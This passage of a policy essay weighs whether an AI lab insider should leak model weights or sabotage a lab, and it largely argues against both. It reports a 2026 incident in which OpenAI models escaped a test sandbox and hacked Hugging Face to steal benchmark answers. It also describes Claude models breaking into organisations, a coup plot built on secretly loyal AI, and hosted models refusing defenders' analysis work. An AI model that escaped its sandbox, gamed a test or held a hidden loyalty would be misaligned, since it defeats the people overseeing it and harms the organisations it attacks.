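| All three labs pause and computing power stops growing | 66% |
| All three labs pause and computing power keeps growing | 70% |
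| One lab pauses, the others continue unchanged, and computing power keeps growing | 73% |

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so labs that pause for three months return with about 1.4 times as much. They then work faster and finish only about 1.1 months later than they would have without the pause. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies might use a pause to generate training data for later, and that they would keep finding ways to run AI models more cheaply.

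A longer pause could create a larger problem later. The AI Futures Project calls computing power that an international agreement keeps out of AI development "dry tinder", because it could fuel very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. An insider's delay is unlikely to last long enough for this to matter much, but it may well also be too short to do much good. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that people could probably solve the problem of aligning AI, but not in three months.

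Rivals limit what delaying one company can achieve. Suppose an insider stops the test-case leader for five months. The nearest rival catches up after three, so the stoppage delays the frontier by three months at most, and the rival then takes the lead. If the rival is less careful, the insider may have made things worse.

A leak lowers this limit by however much time the weights save the rival. An insider who leaks therefore reduces the time that anyone, including a careful chief executive, can later gain by pausing.

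A leader can slow down for longer if its followers depend on it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls an early slowdown "basically free" if China's progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms. Followers would have less new material to copy during a slowdown, but a leak would give them more.

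A lasting cut in research by one lab reduces risk more than a single pause, but far less than a common rule. In Gan's model, if one of three labs permanently cuts its research to the level that is best for the group, the others cut theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% when the same limit binds all three, so one lab's cut achieves about 27% of the possible reduction. A smaller cut could even prompt rivals to speed up, which happens with three labs when the prize for commercial leadership is worth less than three times what each lab would keep without it.

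The alignment roadmap considers an argument for unilateral restraint even if the leading company loses its lead. The company would stop improving its models, let others overtake it, and put everything into safety research that the new leader could use. This sacrifice would also show governments that the company meant its warnings. According to the roadmap, rivals probably wouldn't apply the research successfully, and chief executives would strongly resist the idea. An insider can argue openly for this kind of restraint, but neither a leak nor sabotage would get a company to adopt it.

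A common rule solves more of these problems. The best version would reduce the risk to 47%, even if it could delay Gan's three labs by no more than 12 months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines a much longer delay, in which the American and Chinese governments push superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) back from 2030 to 2040. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

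David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, opposes domestic rules partly because he thinks China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already regulates data labelling and the identification of AI-generated content more strictly than the United States does. That is a fair reply about regulation in general, but neither kind of rule limits the speed of frontier development. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could pause and then speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This works only while the United States has a lead it can give up.

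### Threats between states

Some strategists want governments to slow dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each state would hold back. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of the plan by arguing that powerful states would probably make such threats anyway, and that agreed measures could make the situation more stable.

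*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption behind the proposal and any similar threat: states must be able to detect a project at a stage when stopping it would still prevent the development of smarter-than-human systems. *Against racing to AGI* objects that the threats could lead to military escalation. If projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

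This argument doesn't justify sabotage by an insider. Deterrence succeeds when nobody carries out the threat, which requires the other side to know what conduct would trigger it and to be able to stop in time. A saboteur acting in secret doesn't tell the company what it must do to avoid the sabotage. The company may conclude only that it has a security problem, and the project's other opponents may lose the trust they need to argue for a pause.

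In the same proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues pair deterrence with nonproliferation because they expect widely available AI hackers and virologists to make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They want states to keep weights away from these actors, which includes working to "prevent ideological leaks". A government can identify and threaten a few large projects that need enormous data centres, but it can't do the same to an unknown number of people who have downloaded a model.

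## Would a leak force regulation?

Governments often ignore expert warnings about a technology and then act quickly once it has hurt people. An insider who believes this, and who expects frontier AI to end in catastrophe without binding rules, could reason that some harm has to come first and that it had better come early. In this view, leaking a model that can cripple hospitals for a few weeks would lead to the same regulation as a later disaster with a model that could kill millions, with far less harm.

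### Waiting for the first foreshock

Scott Alexander defended the premise of this argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), an essay about open-weight models in general that doesn't discuss leaks. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence that the public "hates preparing for impending threats, but loves reacting" to them. He concludes that people who worry about AI should put political effort into preventive rules only where waiting for the first "foreshock" of a disaster would be too late.

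He thinks the problem of crime with open-weight models can wait, because criminals will do billions of dollars of damage, companies will face lawsuits, and then everyone will panic and ban open-weight AI. He also expects AI to make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and the government to ban everything as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people.

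Alexander makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win in one strike. Many safety-motivated insiders fear this kind of takeover. If it would come without warning, the harm from a leaked model would have to serve as the warning. Voters would have to see a wave of hacking and conclude that they need rules against AI takeover, which is a quite different danger.

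He also recommends waiting for the harm rather than causing it. If governments will react to the first serious misuse of models that developers publish anyway, nobody has to leak a model to prompt that reaction.

Alexander acknowledges that the strongest objection to his view is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no attempts between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. He thinks attempts would more likely become more frequent, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. A leak makes the objection stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that public models double the effectiveness of an attack today, that this figure doubles every two months, and that someone makes an attempt once a year on average. The figure takes about 18 months to rise from 2 to 1,000, and there is a 22% chance that nobody makes an attempt in that time. There is a 39% chance that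 the first attempt comes within six months, while the figure is still below 16. The leak in the test case moves the public six months ahead, so anyone who made an attempt in those months would already have the sixteenfold model. This would remove the early period in which Alexander is relying on an attack to teach the lesson while doing little harm.

### From harm to a binding rule

A leak would bring the leaked model itself under control only if the model caused visible harm, investigators traced the harm to the leak, a government responded with a binding rule, and the rule reached the copies. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

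| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The model causes harm that the public notices | 60% | 60% |
| Investigators trace the harm to the leaked model | 50% | 30% |
| A government adopts a binding rule in response | 40% | 12% |
| The rule takes the copies away from people who would misuse them | 1% | 0.12% |

Someone more hopeful about politics could reasonably double the third figure. But even if the first three steps were certain, the chance of recovering the copies would be only 1%, and that is generous, because it is unlikely that every one of 1,000 holders would delete the file. A law against hosting or possessing the model would reduce casual use, but it would face the same obstacles as a takedown notice or a court order.

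The insider can fairly reply that the rule is meant for the next model, not for recovering the leaked copies. The relevant figure is then the 12% chance that governments adopt such a rule after a leak. In the earlier example where defenders would have used the lead, the leak added 420 units of harm, so the rule would have to be worth 420 ÷ 0.12, or 3,500 units, to make up for it. But governments might adopt such a rule without a leak, since AI models already cause incidents. If the chance of that is 8%, the leak adds only four percentage points, and the rule would have to be worth 420 ÷ 0.04, or 10,500 units, which is 25 times the harm.

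An insider who expects a catastrophe may well value a good rule that highly. But they should then value anything else that adds four points just as highly, and giving evidence to a legislator or regulator might add them without the 420 units.

The insider needs the leak to do enough harm to frighten a legislature into regulating, but no more, and can't control how much harm it does. The LLaMA leak did so little visible harm that it led to a letter to Meta from two senators but no new law.

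### Publishing a flaw so that someone fixes it

A leak could look like a larger version of an accepted tactic in computer security, which is to force action by publishing. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor privately and sets a date, often 90 days away, for publishing the details. Vendors who might have ignored a private report then have good reason to fix the flaw before it becomes public.

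Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined how well this precedent transfers to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so they learn less from its publication than it might seem.

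Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for owners to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In their example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that. Detection helps only up to a point. The team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect from then on, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant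 share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

They were writing about research publications, when the main worry was fake text from models like OpenAI's GPT-2. Since then, AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, and software is the field where patches work best. Mozilla's hundreds of fixes show that a powerful model can help defenders a great deal. The comparison with flaw disclosure therefore fits hacking better than it did in 2020.

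Leaking a model doesn't compare very well with reporting a security flaw. A researcher who reports a flaw tells one vendor what to fix. With a leaked model, anyone can look for flaws in anyone's software, and the vendors get no private notice or deadline. Giving the model to software makers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is much closer to what security researchers do.

A law can take years to pass, and it wouldn't change the existing copies of the leaked weights. The insider may be thinking of regulation as a software patch and the government as the vendor, but a patch takes weeks and usually installs itself.

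Shevlane and Dafoe also write that a publication most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it themselves. They note that published weights are especially useful to those who can't afford to train a model. A criminal group that can rent a server for $12,500 a week, but can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, is in that zone.

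They reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Instead, researchers should each ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, which is a stricter standard than judging a single publication by its marginal effect. By that standard, an insider could justify a leak only if they were willing to see every equally worried employee, at every company, leak weights too.

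### Leaked documents and leaked tools

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many classified documents. The first story, on 5 June, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A presidential review and several lawsuits followed, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government relied on didn't authorise the programme. On 2 June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection.

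The disclosures clearly contributed to this reform. The government had kept the programme secret, and both the court and Congress addressed the programme directly. Congress also had a deadline, since the programme's legal authority had lapsed the day before. Even so, reform took almost two years, about four times as long as the leaked model in the test case would keep its advantage.

American officials said the disclosures helped foreign targets avoid surveillance, so leaked documents can also do harm. But reading them did not give anyone the ability to collect a country's phone records.

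The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members nobody has publicly identified, began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue along with other methods of spreading, and the White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Some of that damage would probably have happened without the leaked tools. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so states as well as criminals benefited from the release.

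The policy response was modest. A few days after WannaCry, members of Congress introduced a bill to put into law a procedure for American agencies to decide whether to report a flaw to its vendor or keep it for their own use. The bill didn't pass. In November 2017 the White House published the procedure that agencies use. It applied to the government's handling of flaws and did nothing about the leaked tools, which attackers continued to use for years against computers without the patch.

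The leak that did billions of dollars of damage led to a published procedure, while the one that gave nobody a weapon led to a statute. If visible harm were what forces regulation, we would expect the opposite. Two cases don't establish a rule, and the expiry date gave surveillance reform unusual help. But these cases don't support the idea that an insider has to release something dangerous to get a law.

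### The Hugging Face incident

A serious AI incident happened in July 2026 without a leak. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The Center for AI Safety reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, and that OpenAI had removed their guardrails for the test. Without being told to, the models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers instead of solving one of the problems.

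Saunders gives a timeline from Reuters in *AIPolitics 25*. The first attempt to escape came around 9 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two companies first spoke around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the agents had run their own code on 41 servers. OpenAI also admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

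Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but it couldn't tell which model had attacked it, or even whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model. The answer became public because OpenAI checked its own logs and admitted responsibility. A criminal who runs a leaked model on private machines controls the logs and has no reason to share them. The 50% chance of tracing the harm, given in the table above, may therefore be too high.

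### What the incident changed

Some of the consequences are fairly certain. OpenAI paused part of its research and tightened its controls, citing the hack. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own models for escapes, and Anthropic found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations, as early as April. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

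Two members of Congress were dissatisfied with the investigation. On 2 September, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) released a reply to OpenAI in which Casar, a Texas Democrat, said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation. OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had asked for. A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter in which Blumenthal, one of the senators who had written to Meta about LLaMA, complained that OpenAI had reportedly restricted independent auditing of the failures.

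For other events, the only evidence of a link to the incident is that they came after it. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the incident may well have led more people to sign it. But the letter is about automated AI research, and its organisers had presumably started before 21 July, since they had more than a thousand names within a day. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. By then their companies had other reasons to worry, including the growing abilities of their unreleased models.

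Outside groups tried to use the incident to get laws passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it a "warning shot". In *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, Public Citizen called for an immediate congressional investigation and complained that companies were building powerful AI systems without legally binding standards.

The main federal response so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The journalist Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead,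 project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On 3 December Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The Accord may be a response to the incident, the next step in a policy that was already under way, or some of both. In April, Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos pushed the administration towards a larger role. An executive order followed on 2 June, more than a month before the hack. According to CGTN (2026), the order told federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse in which they and companies would voluntarily work together to find and fix software flaws. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies urged Trump to publish the government's new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which they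 traced to that order.

The Center for AI Safety newsletter that covered the incident also listed two proposals for binding rules. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Both depend on the developer still controlling its model. After a leak, the copies would keep running even if the developer fully obeyed a shutdown order.

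California already had a binding law on frontier models when the hack happened. But under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and the hack physically hurt no one.

An incident can also create pressure in different directions. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. It said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but campaigners for more open weights could use the incident as easily as campaigners for fewer. An insider who leaks a model to get strict regulation can't control what legislators conclude from the leak.

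Five months is a short time for a legislature, and a binding law may still come. But even with an identified victim, a developer that admitted responsibility and several members of Congress demanding answers, the incident had led only to voluntary commitments by early December. A leak would probably have fewer of these advantages. Any political effect the incident had came without anyone publishing weights, and OpenAI could still stop the models that caused it.

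### What happened to three people who shared information

Sharing information can also lead to dismissal. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, citing a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It gave no further details.

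Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni give a different account. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they kept within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and he said the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by the people who monitor them. He wrote that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked. She wrote that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

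Much of this remains in dispute, and nobody outside OpenAI can settle it on the public evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Plans A to E and then worked at the research group Redwood Research. The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

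The same lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the hack, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This supports an insider's view that internal warnings don't work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack first, but only OpenAI could reveal whose models were responsible.

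The dismissals could make insiders more willing to take drastic steps, because the ordinary ones now look risky. Korbak and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but they warn that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to give outside auditors lasting access and to set out clearly how staff may work with safety groups. They also deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that are harder to monitor, and say the resulting article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such designs. Even a leak that involves no weights can apparently set back the safety work it was meant to help.

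### Legal protection for reporting risks

The law protects some insiders who report certain AI risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

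In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects reports made inside a company or to the authorities, but it protects public disclosure only under certain conditions, such as when earlier reports brought no adequate action or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The worker must also have reasonable grounds to think that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An insider would struggle to show this for a file of weights, because test results or internal messages could reveal the same breach.

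The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. That could cover a confidential report about a model, but publishing the weights would not be confidential.

Whistleblower protections have gaps. Much of what worries insiders may be legal, and California's law covers only some employees. The law's list of protected recipients doesn't include outside safety organisations, so an employee who takes a concern to a group like METR can't count on the law's protection.

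## Would a leak end a dangerous monopoly?

Reporting a danger to the authorities works only if they are willing and able to act. An insider may fear that a company's leaders, or officials working with them, will use a frontier model to take over a country, and that no regulator will stop them in time. This is probably the most serious case for a leak, because the insider wants to end a monopoly on a capability, and publishing the weights does give that capability to other people.

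### How AI could help a few people seize power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the danger in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). To take over a country today, plotters need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running, and any of these people can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

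Forethought expects this protection to weaken once AI surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The chief executive of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they serve the chief executive while appearing to serve their users. A few people could also gain exclusive access to capabilities far beyond anyone else's and use them to hack an army's robots or build weapons of their own.

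A plot could combine all of these. The chief executive first replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow orders. Those systems build a secret loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after. Eventually the army buys robots that these systems designed, and during the coup the robots obey the chief executive. Most of this happens inside the company, where few people are left to object. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty, especially if the company's AI is much better than theirs.

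Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this would require both much more capable AI than existed then and wide use of obedient or secretly loyal systems in armies and governments. AI has advanced quickly since, but no army has replaced its soldiers with AI.

Exclusive access to the model is the only danger a leak can directly reduce. A leak doesn't stop a president from buying obedient robots. If the leaked model is secretly loyal to the chief executive, it serves that executive no matter who runs it.

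### What Forethought recommends instead

Forethought wants companies to disclose what their models can do, what rules they train the models to follow and how they divide computing power among different uses. It also wants them to give several independent institutions access to the models, including auditors, government testing centres and legislators from all major parties. Armies should buy AI from more than one developer, so that no single company could subvert all of it.

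Its security advice is the opposite of leaking the weights. Companies should protect them even from their own senior executives, who might otherwise remove a model's guardrails or insert a secret loyalty. One suggested measure is to take a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several safe places, so that people can later check whether anyone has tampered with the weights.

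Forethought accepts that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. It rejects this because some capabilities are dangerous in themselves, and recommends a different audience for each kind:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Usually the public, and otherwise a wide group that includes all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then more users |
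| AI research | Employees and auditors |
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

A developer can approximate this with a hosted model by giving different users different permissions, but a leak can't, because one file of weights contains all four kinds of capability.

Most of the protection against a plot comes from the first few institutions with access to a company's models. If ten institutions have access, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a plot, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Giving everyone else the model could add at most three percentage points, but every criminal who can rent a server would also have it. Real institutions might share a blind spot, which would lower the 97%, but members of the public who had only the weights would probably miss the same things.

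A leak does have one advantage over shared access, which is that nobody can take back leaked weights. This helps when the people who control access are themselves the danger. A leader preparing to seize power can cancel an auditor's account, and Forethought acknowledges that such a leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. But after a leak, that leader can still train a stronger model and keep it private.

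### Who could run the most copies

After a leak, everyone has the same model, but some can run far more copies than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the largest developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia accelerator. The middle estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

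These figures give a rough number of copies, if each separate conversation or task counts as one copy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could produce about 6 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, if each request included 25,000 tokens of input. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's supply, or 8 million H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent would produce about 750 tokens a second. The test-case model is three times as large and might produce a third as many. If each copy needs 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch's calculation, one H100-equivalent could run about seven copies.

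| Who runs the leaked model | H100-equivalents | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer, if it has Anthropic's computing power | 1,190,000 | 8.5 million |
| A rival with SpaceX's computing power | 615,000 | 4.4 million |
| A university with 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 7,100 |
| A group renting one server of eight B300s | 19 | 140 |

The last column could easily be wrong by a large factor, and a single server would probably do worse than the table suggests, because large clusters are more efficient. But the developer could still run about 60,000 copies for every one the small group could run.

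Whether this matters depends on the task. A few copies may be enough for a criminal gang to break into a hospital's network, or for an opposition party to get good strategic advice. Designing a new generation of weapons or replacing a civil service would take an enormous number. A leak therefore does most to equalise abilities that need little computing power, including many kinds of crime, and least to equalise those Forethought most fears a coup leader having.

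More computing power exists outside the leading developers than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 and that the top five developers probably used less than half. By the figures above, they used about 6 million, which leaves about 10 million. If opponents of a coup could use an eighth of those 10 million, they could run as many copies as the test-case developer.

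According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A leak would put these companies, and any foreign government with large data centres, in a much better position to challenge the developer. An insider who worries about one country dominating the rest might welcome that. A leak would do much less for ordinary citizens.

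The same companies could also restrain a developer without a leak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. If either developer were clearly planning a coup, the owners could switch off the computers it rents, or a court could order them to. This wouldn't work against Google, which owns its data centres, or against a government that had the cloud companies on its side.

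Open-weight models can sometimes run on far more computing power than their developer has. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those customers, though few established companies would host a leaked model.

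The imbalance may also grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start out using a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and keep outgrowing the total by that margin. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. By then, someone who wanted to use a leaked model against its developer might find few machines left to rent.

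The developer would also have newer models by then. The *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. This may be wrong, but if something like it happened, an earlier model on rented servers would provide very little protection.

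### When a leak could work

A leak could still be the best available choice if all of these were true:

1. The company's lead is decisive, so that with exclusive access to the model it could overpower everyone else, and without it could not.
2. The people who would resist have the computers and skill to use the leaked model in time.
3. The harm that criminals and hostile states would do with the model is limited and clearly smaller than the harm of a coup.
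4. The insider has reliable evidence that someone is plotting to seize power.
5. Nothing narrower would stop the plot, such as giving the evidence to legislators, courts or the press.

So far, no company has used its lead of a few months over open-weight models to overpower anyone. Forethought warns that this could change once AI automates AI research, because progress might then be so fast that a few months' delay would leave everyone else too far behind to catch up.

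But a model that could determine who rules a country would also be extremely useful to terrorists. A more decisive lead makes it less likely that misuse of the leaked weights would be limited.

An insider would also find it hard to tell a plot from ordinary business. A chief executive who demands unmonitored access to the best model might be planning a coup, or might just want to work faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of companies have a plot, and that an insider would see alarming signs at 90% of those companies and at 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 companies, 90 would have both a plot and alarming signs, while 495 would have only the signs. An insider who saw the signs and concluded there was a plot would be right only about 15% of the time.

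Better evidence would raise that figure, but it would also make a leak less necessary. If an insider can prove that a chief executive is planning a coup, publishing the proof lets employees refuse to work, cloud companies cut off access to their machines, and legislators intervene. Publishing fails if all of those people are part of the plot or powerless against it. But then the plotters probably control most of the large data centres too, so opponents would have little hardware to run the leaked model on.

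Timing is also a problem, because the danger is greatest after a company has replaced most of its researchers with AI and only a few leaders can use the best models. By then, few people would be both able and willing to leak the weights. In the test case, 200 people still have access to the model. They can compare what they know and object together, which might well stop a plot at that stage.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 50% chance of being true, all five would hold about 3% of the time. The real figure is probably much lower, because a decisive lead makes limited misuse less likely and good evidence makes a narrower remedy more likely. All five could still hold if a plot began suddenly, with the government on the company's side and a foreign power able to use the weights at once. But many insiders who believed they were in that situation would be mistaken.

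### The Los Alamos spies

Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, helped break the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Both worked at Los Alamos, where the United States built the first bombs, and each separately gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Fuchs, a committed communist who had fled Nazi Germany, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. He confessed to spying in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Hall was 19 when he contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. He described to the Soviets the plutonium bomb, the kind later dropped on Nagasaki. American investigators questioned him in 1951 but never charged him.

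Hall's motive was close to that of an insider who fears a monopoly on AI. In 1997, without admitting to any specific act, he said he had thought the world would be safer if Moscow also had the bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* quotes his wife, who recalled his fear that the United States "might become a very reactionary power after the war" and use a nuclear monopoly to dictate to other countries.

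The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies who spilled atomic bomb secrets* points out that it was the same type as the Nagasaki bomb. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project one to two years. Soviet physicists were good enough to design a bomb themselves, and they had to wait for uranium and for the factories to process it. Without the spies, the American monopoly would probably have ended in 1950 or 1951.

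People still disagree about whether the spies made the world safer. The journalist David Lindorff argues in *Spy for No Country* that they did. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) describes his argument that Hall and Fuchs ended the monopoly and brought about mutual assured destruction, under which neither side could use nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, which is at least consistent with his view.

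Considerable evidence counts against this view. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to dictate to the world, as Hall had feared it would, although it had few bombs for much of that time. Within months of the Soviet test, Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South, and some historians think the bomb made him bolder. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) notes that four days after Fuchs confessed, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The confession probably wasn't the reason, because American officials had been arguing about that weapon since the Soviet test.

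The Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the spies, but they helped it get one a year or two sooner. They therefore deserve neither credit for decades of peace nor blame for the whole arms race. But the Korean War, which killed millions of people, began in those one or two years. Without a Soviet bomb, Stalin might have refused to support the invasion, or the United States might have felt free to use nuclear weapons in Korea. Nobody can settle which was more likely.

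Even if Lindorff is right, the example gives little support to a leak, because it is closer to a theft on behalf of one rival government. Fuchs and Hall gave their secrets to a single state, which still needed four years and an enormous industry to use them. Once that state had the bomb, other states could deter it because they knew who it was and could threaten its cities. A leak gives a finished model to every state and to anyone else with enough hardware, including groups that nobody can find or threaten.

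### The argument over open weights in July 2026

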